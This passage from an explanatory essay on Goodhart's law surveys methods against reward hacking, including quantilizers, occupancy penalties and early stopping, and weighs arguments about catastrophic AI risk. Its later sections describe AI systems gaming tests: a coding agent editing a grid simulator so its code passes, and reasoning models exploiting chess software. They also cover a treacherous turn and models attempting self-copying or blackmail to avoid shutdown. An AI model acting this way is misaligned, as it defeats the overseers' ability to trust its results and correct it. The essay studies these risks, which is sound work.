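Uncertainty about the reward may not be enough to keep the robot out of the lava. Suppose each step costs 1 point, and the robot can take 4 steps across one patch of lava or 8 steps around it. If the lava is equally likely to be worth −10, 0 or +10, crossing it has an expected reward of −4, compared with −8 for going around. A robot that maximizes expected reward therefore drives into the lava. To address this, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues combined their method with risk-averse planning. In the worst case, crossing gives −14 and going around still gives −8, so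 a robot that compares worst cases goes around.

They report that this approach did much better than following the written reward literally, but they tested it in small grid worlds. The approach requires knowing which environment the designer had in mind, and exact calculation is impractical because every possible reward requires solving a new planning problem. A cautious robot will also avoid unfamiliar terrain that is safe, such as a new pavement.

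The lava example also shows that a hand-written rule may not mean the same thing everywhere. Alice's robot recognizes terrain with a learned classifier, which may label lava as a dirt path. If it does, her rule about dirt paths applies to lava, even though its wording hasn't changed.

### Written rubrics and learned judges

Rubrics also combine the two kinds of proxy, since a language model judges each answer against written criteria. Developers can read the criteria and notice what is missing, which they can't do with a single learned score. But the criteria can still omit things, as penalized logP does, and the model can accept an answer that meets none of them.

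Splitting the judgement into parts helps if the judge's errors are independent. If the judge wrongly passes a worthless answer 10% of the time on each of five criteria, and the errors are independent, the chance of it passing all five is 1 in 100,000. If the same phrase causes the error on every criterion, the chance stays at 10%. Zhao and colleagues found that a few trivial phrases worked across many questions, so shared errors are a serious possibility. In the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, better rubrics delayed the decline in quality but did not prevent it.

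How a developer combines a rule with a learned checker also matters. Huang and colleagues' hybrid accepts an answer if either checker does, which rescues correct answers in odd formats but lets through any wrong answer the learned checker accepts. Requiring both to accept would block "{" but also bring back all the rule's wrong rejections. A rule that only screens out blank or meaningless answers before they reach the learned checker might be a better compromise, although it would stop only the tricks its author had thought of.

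### Where people can write rules at all

Task differences confound comparisons between the two kinds of proxy, because people write exact rules mainly for tasks with checkable answers. In a maths problem, matching the known answer is very nearly the goal, so the rule leaves an optimizer little to exploit. DeepSeek's success with rules may be due as much to this as to the rules being hand-written. Developers usually use learned reward models for harder tasks, such as judging helpfulness, so these models would have a worse record even if they were built equally well.

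Even within mathematics, the choice between a learned checker and a rule-based one can matter less when the answers are simple. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) compared the two as training rewards and found that a strong learned checker matters most when answers are hard to verify. Many answers in the first maths collection that Huang and colleagues used are plain numbers, which rules handle well.

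A fair test would give both kinds of proxy the same goal, optimize them equally hard and judge the results by a third measure. Huang and colleagues come closest to this. In their experiments, one learned checker beat the hand-written rules, while another did worse than the rules on two of the three collections. This is decent evidence that learned checkers are often more accurate on ordinary answers and that some fail badly under optimization, but it doesn't show that learned proxies extrapolate worse in general. DeepSeek acknowledges that dependable rewards are hard to construct for tasks such as writing. The realistic hand-written alternative for such a task might be a word count, and maximizing it would produce very long essays.

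## Methods that keep optimization within the range of the data

Learned and hand-written proxies are both most reliable near the cases where people checked them, so a developer can reduce the risk from either kind by limiting how far an optimizer moves from those cases. Every method of doing this requires extra knowledge, such as a safe starting distribution or an estimate of how good the proxy is.

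### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the *quantilizer* as an alternative to systems that always take the highest-scoring action. One of her examples is a system instructed to make money on the stock market, whose objective gives no weight to avoiding a crash. A quantilizer starts from a trusted distribution of actions, such as those a human trader might take, weighted by how likely each one is. It ranks the actions by the proxy and picks one at random from the top fraction q. If q is 1, it imitates the trader. As q shrinks towards 0, it approaches the highest-scoring action the trader would ever take.

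Suppose each action has a cost c, zero or more, that the proxy leaves out. Picking from the top fraction q makes any action at most 1/q times as common as it was, so the density ratio w never exceeds 1/q. The expected cost is therefore

E_Q[c] = E_P[w × c] ≤ E_P[c]/q.

With q = 0.01, a quantilizer's expected cost is at most 100 times that of the trusted distribution. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), quantilizing is the best strategy among those that limit the cost in this way.

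In the essay contest, the marking program gives one average essay in 10,000 a mark of 10. If the organizers draw the winner at random from the top fraction q of a very large pool, the results are:

| q | Chance that an overrated essay wins | Average true quality of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1% | 1.8 |
| 1% | 1% | 2.6 |
| 0.1% | 10% | 3.1 |
| 0.01% | 100% | 0.0 |

The program's average error on a random essay is 0.001, so for q = 0.01 the guarantee limits the winner's average error to 0.1, which is its actual value here. A larger pool doesn't increase this error, whereas giving the prize to the essay with the highest of 100,000 marks produced a winner of average quality. But the organizers still have to choose q, and at q = 0.0001 a quantilizer does as badly as a maximizer.

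The guarantee depends on how rare dangerous actions are in the trusted distribution. If one in a million of the trader's actions would crash the market, a 0.01-quantilizer crashes it at most once in 10,000 choices. If one in a hundred would, the guarantee allows a crash every time, which happens if those actions also score highest. A learned imitation of the trader can also introduce dangerous actions that the trader doesn't take. Likewise, the learned model of bridges produces a nonsensical design once in a thousand draws, and such designs would make up 10% of a 0.01-quantilizer's choices.

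MIRI also notes that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. One reason is that density ratios multiply across steps. Picking from the top 1% three times in a row can make a sequence of actions a million times as likely as it was under the base distribution. To keep the factor at 100 over ten steps, a quantilizer would have to pick from the top 63% each time, excluding only the bottom 37%.

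*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) showed that the guarantee also depends on a limit to hidden benefits, meaning how much the proxy can underrate an action. Suppose 99% of the trader's actions have a hidden benefit of 1, and the top-scoring 1% have a hidden cost of 99. These average zero, so the trader looks harmless, but a 0.01-quantilizer incurs the hidden cost of 99 every time. If there is no limit on hidden costs or benefits, only plain imitation has a guarantee.

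Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with flawed proxies. In one, the proxy rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward, and an agent that maximized it fell over. The quantilizers beat the maximizing agent on all three tasks, but they clearly beat plain imitation only with the hopping robot and did somewhat worse on the other two. The guarantee applied to only one of the three tasks, a pinball game, which was among those two. Scarce data may have contributed, since the top 1% of 380 recorded pinball games is fewer than four games.

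The post *Quantilizers and Generative Models* objects that quantilizing adds little optimization for the computation it requires, and probably can't compete with training a bigger model for longer. Finding one action in the top 1% takes about 100 samples on average, and a developer who wants stronger selection has to weaken the quantilizer's guarantee.

### Correlated proxies

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking relative to a *base policy*, an existing way of acting such as ordinary human driving. A proxy is *r-correlated* if it has a correlation of r > 0 with the true reward over the states and actions that occur under the base policy. *Reward hacking* occurs when a policy optimized for such a proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

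This definition excludes proxies that never tracked the goal. It also excludes policies that still beat the base policy, even if their true reward has fallen from an earlier peak. In the traffic simulation, average speed is a correlated proxy because human drivers who go faster have shorter journeys. Leaving a car on the ramp forever is reward hacking because human drivers would do better.

Let a be the increase in the average proxy over the base policy and g the increase in the average true reward. Both are in standard deviations, measured under the base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

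g ≥ (a − √((1 − r²)χ²))/r.

Here χ² compares the policies' *occupancy measures*, which describe how often each policy reaches each state and takes each action there. The result follows from writing the proxy as the sum of a part proportional to the true reward and a remainder uncorrelated with it. The remainder averages zero under the base policy. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a new policy can raise that average by at most √((1 − r²)χ²). Any further increase in the proxy must come from an increase in the true reward.

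The theorem suggests maximizing the average proxy minus a penalty:

average proxy − λ√χ², with λ = σ√(1 − r²),

where σ is the proxy's standard deviation under the base policy. A better proxy needs a weaker penalty. If the new policy does something the base policy never does, χ² is infinite and the theorem guarantees nothing.

### Small changes that lead somewhere else

Developers of chatbots usually penalize differences between the probabilities that the old and new models give to each action. This penalty can stay small even when the new policy leads to very different situations. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, the proxy put too much weight on the cost of insulin, and the optimized policy tended to give slightly less of it at each step. Its choices looked much like the base policy's, but the patients' blood sugar ended up far outside the healthy range. If each hour's dose left blood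 sugar 3 mg/dl higher than the base policy's dose would, and nothing corrected the difference, it would grow to 144 mg/dl in two days.

Penalizing differences in occupancy addresses this because it compares the blood sugar levels that patients reach. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no penalty on single actions can give a similar guarantee in general. The two kinds of penalty are equivalent for a chatbot that answers one prompt at a time, but they differ when a model acts over many steps, as coding agents do.

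They compared the penalties in five settings: traffic, diabetes, a pandemic simulation whose proxy ignored the political damage from restrictions, a chatbot, and a small grid world. In the grid world, a robot waters tomatoes but also gets reward for standing in a sprinkler, because all the tomatoes look watered from there. The table gives the median true reward over five runs (higher is better), in thousands for traffic and diabetes.

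| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Diabetes | Chatbot | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| KL penalty on single actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| χ² penalty on single actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| χ² penalty on states and actions reached | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | same as above | 9.17 |
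| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | not tested | 8.54 |

Without a penalty, every policy did much worse than the base policy. Penalties on single actions prevented this, but gave almost no improvement over the base policy in the pandemic and diabetes simulations. The occupancy penalty achieved about 85% of the improvement from training on the true reward in the diabetes simulation, but only 11% in the pandemic simulation. Keeping a policy close to the base policy also rules out large changes that would help.

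These results somewhat overstate how well the methods would work in practice, because the researchers picked the best penalty strength for each method using the true reward, which a developer wouldn't have. The chatbot's "true" reward was itself just a larger reward model. Laidlaw and colleagues did not train on it directly because they found that enough optimization could exploit it too.

Calculating the occupancy penalty exactly is infeasible in a large environment, so the method trains a second network to tell the two policies' behaviour apart and uses its output to estimate the density ratio. This estimate is itself a learned proxy, and it can be wrong about the unfamiliar states that matter most.

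A KL penalty has a further weakness when the base policy is a learned imitation of people. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that the penalty does not reliably control an advanced agent when the imitation is a Bayesian prediction of a trusted policy. With too little data to determine what a person would do in a new situation, the predictor has to give some probability to actions the person would never take. If it gives a disastrous action a probability of 1 in 1,000, an agent that always takes that action has a KL divergence from the imitation of only 6.9 nats, less than that of choosing the best of 10,000 answers. The agent's divergence from the real person would be infinite, because the person would never take that action.

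### Planning for the worst correlated proxy

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, consider every possible true reward whose correlation with the proxy is r. Their method chooses the policy that does best under the worst of these. In the notation above, the worst case is

g = ra − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − a²).

We can compare this with the earlier bound for best-of-n, treating each answer as a single action. Suppose the proxy scores are normally distributed and r is 0.8:

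| Draws | Proxy gain (a) | Gain guaranteed by Laidlaw and colleagues | Worst case from Liu and colleagues | Gain if proxy and goal are jointly normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.93 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.37 | 0.40 | 1.23 |
| 100 | 2.51 | −2.1 | −1.9 | 2.01 |

The newer bound is tighter, but both are positive under the same condition, a² > (1 − r²)χ², so they identify the same policies as certain to beat the base policy. The newer bound gives a better estimate of how much those policies gain, so it can change which policy looks best. Both bounds are very conservative if the proxy's errors are well behaved, as the last column shows.

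In tests on the same five settings, Liu and colleagues report better worst-case results than the earlier method and competitive true rewards. The better worst-case results are expected, because their method maximizes the worst-case score. A more convincing result is that their policies had higher average reward and lower variance in the traffic and pandemic simulations when they sampled 1,000 possible true rewards at each level of correlation. They also found that the earlier method's second network was undertrained, so the method's policies still reached states that never occurred under the base policy. Longer training reduced this considerably.

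Planning for every correlated reward can make a policy too conservative, since many of those rewards are absurd. A variant of the method considers only rewards that are weighted sums of known features, such as speed and journey time. It gave the best worst-case results when the true reward used those features, but did less well when the true reward depended on others. Both versions need a value for r, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that there is no principled way to choose it.

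### Stopping early

An agent can also optimize the proxy without constraints and stop before the true reward might start to fall. Karwowski and colleagues derived a rule for when to stop, which requires knowing an upper limit θ on the angle between the proxy and the true reward.

Their rule is easiest to see with the walker in the fenced field, who goes east although her goal lies north-north-east. Suppose she knows only that her goal lies within θ degrees of east. While she walks due east, every metre takes her a metre further east. If a fence turns her by an angle φ, she gains only cos φ metres of easting per metre walked. Her goal could lie θ degrees from east on the other side, and then she is moving away from it if φ + θ exceeds 90 degrees. This is the same as

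cos φ < sin θ.

She should therefore stop once her easting per metre drops below sin θ. North-north-east is 67.5 degrees from east, so her threshold is 0.92. Following the fence south-east gives only 0.71, so she stops at the fence. If she had wrongly believed that her goal was within 30 degrees of east, her threshold would have been 0.5, and she would have followed the fence away from her goal.

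The rule also stops her when going on would have helped. If her goal were 22.5 degrees south of east, each metre along the fence would take her 0.92 metres towards it. But with a limit of 67.5 degrees she can't rule out a goal to the north, so she stops and makes none of that progress.

When Karwowski and colleagues applied the rule in their artificial environments, the true reward never fell during training. However, stopping early lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the environment. They therefore recommend the rule mainly where avoiding a fall is essential. A developer would also have to estimate θ, perhaps by having experts evaluate some of the agent's behaviour.

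### Pessimistic selection and ensembles

Best-of-n can be made more cautious without retraining the language model. In their analysis of best-of-n, Huang and colleagues propose choosing answers in a way that penalizes χ² divergence. If we maximize the average proxy minus (β/2)χ², the best density ratio is

w(x) = max(0, (M(x) − λ)/β),

where β is the strength of the penalty and λ is whatever threshold makes w average 1. An answer that scores below λ is never chosen. Above λ, an answer's chance rises in proportion to its excess score, instead of going almost entirely to the top scorer. The algorithm approximates this by drawing answers and randomly accepting or rejecting each one according to its score.

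If the essay contest worked this way with a threshold of 2, an overrated essay would win 9% of the time and the winner's average quality would be 2.4. Neither figure would get worse with more entries. The quantilizer with q = 0.01 does slightly better here because it doesn't favour a mark of 10 over a mark of 3.

Huang and colleagues prove that the regret of their pessimistic method is within a constant factor of the lowest that any method can guarantee, and that drawing more answers does not eventually make it worse. On a set of school maths problems, the accuracy of best-of-n rose and then fell as n increased, while that of the pessimistic method did not fall. But some regret is unavoidable, and no selection method can pick a good answer that the model never produces.

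A developer can also train an *ensemble* of several reward models and use the lowest of their scores. As with the five surrogates for designing a robot's body, this helps only with mistakes that the models don't all share. For example, reward models trained on the same comparisons may all overrate very long answers, and their agreement would then look like evidence that these answers are good.

In Liu and colleagues' chatbot experiment, an ensemble improved only slightly on the base policy's true reward, and its worst-case result was lower than that of their own method. This single comparison used a synthetic judge, so it doesn't show that ensembles are generally weak. Ensembles can also be combined with the other methods, for example by using an ensemble's score as the proxy in a penalized objective.

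### What staying close to the data costs

A farmer who never uses more than 2 sacks of fertilizer avoids the disaster at 30 sacks, but gains at most 1.8 tonnes per field when she could gain 5. The pandemic policy and the walker at the fence miss out on possible gains in the same way. This loss is hard to avoid because existing data alone can't show whether an unfamiliar case is better than anything seen so far or merely looks better.

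New measurements can extend the range of the data, which is why the Atari agents did better when people kept labelling their recent behaviour. Karwowski and colleagues suggest using their stopping rule to decide when to collect more information about the true reward, though they mostly leave this to future work. The walker could stop at the fence and ask whether her goal lies north or south of east, and that one answer would tell her whether to go on.

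The farmer could similarly raise her dose by 2 sacks each season, testing each increase on a few fields before using it more widely. She would measure gains of 3.2 tonnes at 4 sacks, 4.2 at 6, 4.8 at 8 and 5.0 at 10. At 12 sacks the gain would fall to 4.8, and she would know to stop, having lost 0.2 tonnes on those few fields. The drawback is that the trials would take five seasons.

This works because her yield changes gradually and a slightly excessive dose does little damage. Where the true reward can drop abruptly, as in some of Pan and colleagues' simulations, even a small step could cause a large loss. Testing each step on only a few cases limits the damage if a failure in one case doesn't affect the others, as when one field gets too much fertilizer.

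## The argument from failing proxies to catastrophic AI risk

The farmer can afford to ruin a few test fields because she has other fields and another season. Some AI researchers fear that a very capable AI system could fail in a way that leaves no second chance. Their argument builds on extremal Goodhart and has five premises:

1. The system's objective is a proxy for human values, fitted to familiar situations.
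2. The system optimizes this proxy so capably that it reaches unfamiliar situations.
3. In those situations, the proxy and human values separate.
4. The separation is large enough to cause a catastrophe.
5. People don't correct the problem in time.

The conclusion depends on all five premises. In experiments with reward models, robots and molecules, proxies have failed in roughly this way on a small scale, but these experiments provide little evidence about whether a failure would be catastrophic or impossible to correct.

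### Edge instantiation and context disaster

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, set out much of the argument on Arbital, a website for explaining difficult ideas. In *Edge instantiation*, which he last edited in 2016, he argues that for most objectives people might write down or teach, the highest-scoring solution will look to us like a "weird extreme".

Yudkowsky's main example starts from a proposal by Bill Hibbard, an early writer on AI safety, to train AIs to recognize pictures of smiling people and give them the goal of making people smile. Yudkowsky replied that a powerful AI would fill the universe with tiny molecular smiley faces. If the proxy is the number of smiling faces and the amount of material is fixed, the count is highest when the faces are as small as physics allows, because halving the height, width and depth of each face lets the same material make eight times as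 many. Yudkowsky credits the computer scientist Stuart Russell with the general point that maximizing some features of a solution tends to push the unconstrained features to extreme values.

He also argues that simple patches fail. An owner tells an AI to fill a cauldron, which takes four buckets of water, and the AI floods the workplace. If the owner forbids it to move more than 50 kilograms, it may build other machines to do the moving. If the owner gives the maximum score for any filled cauldron, the AI can still build spare machines in case one breaks, which raises the probability of success from 99.9% to 99.99%. These are thought experiments, and they assume that human values are too complex to state in full and that an intelligent system won't adopt them automatically.

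In Arbital's *Context disaster*, Yudkowsky applies the idea to testing. A context disaster occurs when an AI behaves well while it is weak and badly once it has become more capable. Suppose an AI maximizes smiles and has these options:

| Option | Smiles (proxy) | Value to people (goal) |
|---|---|---|
| Do useful work | 10 | 10 |
| Tickle people | 12 | −1 |
| Give people heroin | 1,000 | −1,000 |

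While useful work is the only option, the AI has a perfect record. Once all three are available it chooses heroin, although its objective hasn't changed. In general, let A be the options available during testing and B the larger set available later. The disaster occurs when

G(option in A with the highest M) > 0, but G(option in B with the highest M) < 0,

where 0 is the value of never running the AI.

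A test can also fail because the AI predicts how its developers will react. If it expects them to change its objective after a heroin incident, it may behave well until they can no longer stop it. Yudkowsky calls this a *treacherous turn*. In Garrabrant's scheme, it is closer to adversarial than to extremal Goodhart, because the AI is gaming the developers' test.

### Whether the system maximizes anything

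Few researchers dispute that an AI's training objective is only a proxy for what people want. *Take Goodhart Seriously* adds that a trained system won't fully satisfy even that objective, because the network can't represent the ideal solution exactly, its training data are finite, and training stops before it finds the best settings.

This is correct, but it doesn't show that the difference is large. A chess program that plays one slightly inferior move per game also falls short of its objective. Stopping training early may even make a system safer, because the system then reaches fewer extreme cases.

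A system may also have no objective that it consistently maximizes. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Katja Grace (2022), who works on AI forecasting, describes a machine built from a huge number of if-then reflexes, such as "if body is in hallway, move North". It could reliably tidy a house without looking for strange new ways to do so. Grace expects economic pressure both toward and away from systems that pursue objectives, because buyers want systems that can work out a strategy for themselves but also want to avoid the side effects of pursuing an objective too single-mindedly. The coding agents in *Chasing the Public Score* already behaved quite differently from her tidying machine, since they found ways to raise their scores that nobody had asked for.

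Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, objects that an agent can have real values without searching for whatever scores highest on them. A man who values his relationship doesn't look for the plan that would most strongly convince him it is going well, which might involve a drug or a delusion. He might be tempted by such a plan if he seriously considered it, but his values also affect which plans he thinks of, and he doesn't want to find ones that would fool him. In Turner's view, imperfect values can lead to good decisions as long as the agent doesn't search for their weak points.

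However, something other than the agent may do the searching. A developer who draws a thousand answers and keeps the one the reward model scores highest is searching for the reward model's errors, whatever the language model's values are. The Atari agents didn't need to understand their frozen reward models to exploit them, because training reinforced any behaviour that the models overrated. Similarly, according to Arbital, one strongly optimizing step can be enough to favour an extreme solution in a system designed not to optimize too hard. Turner's objection is therefore strongest for an agent that has finished training and doesn't choose its plans by generating many and ranking them with a learned score.

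### The dispute over generated faces

An AI that optimizes hard could still be safe if it had learned human values accurately enough. Yudkowsky argued that value is fragile. If an AI's objective left out our dislike of boredom, for example, its ideal future might repeat one perfect moment forever. Grace replies that human faces are fragile in the same sense, because a face without a nose looks wrong. Yet image generators almost never leave out the nose. A system trained on many faces makes much smaller errors than a child drawing from memory, who might forget it.

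Grace thinks an AI that learned human values that well might carry them out better than she does. She adds that people's values differ, so a future decided by an AI whose values diverged slightly from yours might be no worse for you than one decided by another person. But nobody knows how close the AI's values would need to be. *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments* (Jenner and Treutlein, 2022) argues against her essay point by point.

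Nate Soares of MIRI replied to Grace that if you asked an AI for the most face-like image possible, the result wouldn't look human. Nguyen and colleagues' fooling images support his claim. Other readers answered that nobody uses a face generator this way. A generator samples from what it has learned, and it produces an ordinary face even from its most probable input. Soares's defenders said that this misses the point because we want an AI to find very good outcomes, not just typical ones. For example, someone who wants an excellent essay has little use for the most probable one.

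Both sides are right about the process they describe, so the disagreement turns on which process a future AI's decisions would resemble. A model trained only to imitate people is sampling, while a planner that scores thousands of plans with a learned value function and carries out the highest-scoring one is maximizing. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty falls in between, because it starts from imitation and ideally multiplies each output's probability by a factor proportional to e^(λM), where M is the proxy score and λ is the strength of optimization.

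Suppose a face generator produces a shapeless blob once in a million images. A learned score gives every real face the same mark but gives the blob 10 points more. The share of blobs then depends on λ:

| λ | Share of blobs |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% |
| 1 | 2% |
| 1.5 | 77% |
| 2 | 99.8% |

At λ = 0 this is Grace's generator, and by λ = 2 it is practically Soares's maximizer. Her point about accuracy still matters. If better training cut the blob's advantage from 10 points to 1, it would take ten times as much optimization to produce the same share of blobs. So good generated faces are encouraging evidence about systems that stay close to imitation, but weak evidence about systems that developers optimize much harder.

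### How much information a safe objective needs

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) try to prove that a fixed proxy leads a sufficiently capable agent to catastrophe. They consider *consequentialist* objectives, which score outcomes regardless of how the agent brought them about. The designer fixes the proxy in advance, and the agent, which knows how its environment works, chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy score.

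Marklund and colleagues compare two kinds of ignorance. A robot controlled by an untrained neural network falls over, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot that maximizes a random objective might rearrange the world beyond recognition. They set a safety threshold between these two levels of performance and call anything below it catastrophic, so a catastrophe in this sense can be much milder than extinction.

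In the simplest version of their model, every outcome is either safe or unsafe. Let s be the share of outcomes that are safe, a the chance that a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome, and v the lowest acceptable probability of a safe result. The proxy must then contain at least

(1/a) × [v log₂(v/s) + (1 − v) log₂((1 − v)/(1 − s))]

bits of information about what the designer wants. The part in square brackets grows with the information needed to identify a safe outcome. The factor 1/a appears because that outcome may be unattainable, so the designer needs a contingency plan with about 1/a alternatives.

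If v is one half and s and a are both one in a million, the minimum is about 9 million bits, or 1.1 megabytes, which a developer could easily supply. If a is one in a trillion, the minimum rises to 1.1 terabytes, whereas making safe outcomes a million times rarer only roughly doubles the minimum. Marklund and colleagues consider much larger amounts of information. For a coding agent, an outcome is a record of everything the agent will observe, which might take terabytes to specify. The contingency plan might need millions or billions of such outcomes.

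The result depends heavily on the assumption that the values of different outcomes are independent, so the agent learns nothing about one outcome's value from another's. Human values aren't independent in this way, since someone who knows that flooding one city is terrible can infer that flooding another would be too. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and prove a second version, in which outcomes fall into known groups and every outcome in a group has the same value. In this version, a is the chance of attaining at least one outcome in a group. If a is one in ten for a broad group, such as outcomes in which nobody gets hurt, the minimum falls to about 90 bits.

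They doubt that such generalization helps much in practice, because similar outcomes may all be attainable or all be unattainable. That is plausible for narrow groups of outcomes but less so for broad ones. But a low minimum wouldn't show that a short description of human values is safe, because the theorem establishes only how much information is necessary.

Their example of a coding agent that runs the software for an energy grid doesn't depend on the exact numbers. The proxy counts power outages and checks whether the code passes simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the thresholds that trigger them, then edits the simulator so its code still passes. The proxy improves while the risk of a huge blackout grows. As with the cauldron, the designer could forbid either trick after discovering it, but there are too many possible tricks to list in advance.

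Marklund and colleagues also prove what they call *Goldilocks' law*, that limited capability can keep a proxy useful. The agent now maximizes λ times the expected proxy, minus the KL divergence from a set of harmless policies chosen without any knowledge of the environment or the designer's wishes. However few bits the designer can supply, there is some proxy and some λ above zero for which the agent does better on average than those policies. This requires only that some of the harmless policies sometimes turn out better than others. The result supports the idea behind KL penalties and early stopping, but developers can't use it to choose λ, and the guaranteed improvement could be tiny.

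Marklund and colleagues claim in their abstract that the results apply to any objective produced by modern AI development. This is true only if the system fully maximizes that objective and the other assumptions hold. Developers usually stop training early and then freeze the system, and Marklund and colleagues leave open when frozen systems are safe.

### An argument from thick tails

*Take Goodhart Seriously* reaches a similar conclusion from the M = G + ξ model, in which optimization eventually lowers the goal G if the discrepancy ξ has a thick enough tail. It argues that thick tails are a plausible default for a general-purpose AI because the discrepancy can grow along any of the many dimensions of human preference that the proxy leaves out. Nobody can write down G exactly, so nobody can measure these tails or predict where optimization starts to do harm. The paper therefore calls for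 limiting optimization, for example by stopping training early or restricting model size.

Uncertainty about the tails is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't make thick tails likely. The mathematical results cover particular families of distributions. Leaving many dimensions out of a proxy isn't enough to produce a thick tail, because the sum of a thousand small independent errors is close to normal, and then only the weak form of Goodhart's law appears. The stronger form requires some errors to be enormous or to share a cause. Errors in proxies for human values may well meet this condition, but the paper doesn't establish that they do.

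The paper links declining performance on the true goal to a loss of human control through *instrumental convergence*, the idea that resources, power and continued operation are useful for almost any goal. On this view, a strongly optimized agent would tend to resist people who try to correct it. As early signs, the paper cites controlled experiments in which AI models tried to copy themselves elsewhere or used blackmail to avoid being shut down. These experiments show that such behaviour is possible, but not that stronger optimization usually leads to it.

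Grace accepts that taking over the world would help with almost any goal, including her own romantic life, if it took no effort or resources. But it takes so much of both that it isn't worth considering for almost any human purpose, and the same might be true of many AI goals. An AI that maximizes Amazon's market share might persuade people to buy far too much without murder ever being its best strategy. Her objection is weaker for an AI that could seize power easily, so this part of the argument depends on how capable the system is as well as on how bad its proxy is.

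### Whether more capable systems would know better

A more capable system could also better understand human values in unfamiliar situations, and one that understood people well would know that nobody wants molecular smiley faces. Defenders of the risk argument have long answered that a superintelligent AI would know what we want but might not care. Knowing what people want helps only if the system's decisions depend on that knowledge, and a system trained to maximize a faulty score may use the knowledge to raise the score.

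Some recent evidence supports this answer. *Take Goodhart Seriously* cites 2025 experiments in which reasoning models such as o3 and DeepSeek-R1 had to beat a chess engine. When they inferred that the engine was too strong, they often exploited flaws in the software to register a win. These models can presumably explain that this isn't how to win at chess, so ignorance of the rules is an unlikely cause. In *Chasing the Public Score*, more capable agents also tended to exploit the visible score more often.

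But the agents in *Shortcutting the Fix* took far fewer shortcuts when told not to. This is some reason for optimism, although even the lower rate would be far too high if each failure were dangerous.

Evidence about larger learned proxies is also mixed. Larger DINOv3 encoders were harder to fool, but the largest Qwen judges were easier to fool than some smaller ones. The counterargument depends on how accurately a capable model represents human values in situations unlike its training data, and none of these experiments measures that.

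Developers could also make fewer situations unfamiliar to an AI. *Broadening the training set for alignment* proposes training AIs on many generated scenarios about critical decisions. In one, a user argues convincingly that the AI must copy itself out of its developer's control to prevent a disaster. The proposal also recommends varying details that shouldn't affect the decision. This could leave fewer untested cases near those decisions, but an optimizer may still find the ones that remain.

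### From a failed proxy to a catastrophe

Marklund and colleagues note that most published examples of reward hacking are benign. The harm depends partly on what the system controls, since the same kind of error that produces gibberish in a maths test could cause a blackout in an energy grid. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* distinguishes extinction from an irreversible collapse of civilization and a permanent loss of human influence over the future. For each, it examines how the harm would spread, why people would fail to stop it and why they couldn't recover. Evidence for one step doesn't necessarily support the next, so research on faulty objectives can't by itself establish a probability of extinction.

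The last premise, that people won't correct the problem in time, is the hardest to test before it matters. The philosopher John Danaher described a "safety test objection" to the whole argument, that developers can test an AI in a restricted environment before releasing it. In Arbital's *Context disaster*, Yudkowsky replies that results from one environment give no statistical guarantee about another, just as drawing balls from one barrel gives none about a different barrel. He adds that the fastest developers may be careless, or may lower their standards if no system passes.

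His reply shows that tests can't guarantee safety, but they can still provide evidence when the two barrels are similar. If capability increased gradually and tests were frequent, each new barrel would be close to the last. In the Atari experiments, fresh human feedback could correct an agent before it settled into exploiting its reward model. Marklund and colleagues suggest updating the objective as the agent learns, though they have not shown that this would prevent a catastrophe.

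Such corrections require a warning that people notice and understand. In Yudkowsky's story about smiles, the developers get a warning when the AI starts tickling people, but they only forbid tickling. They would need to recognize the tickling as a sign of a faulty objective and find a better fix before the AI became capable enough to hide its next failure.
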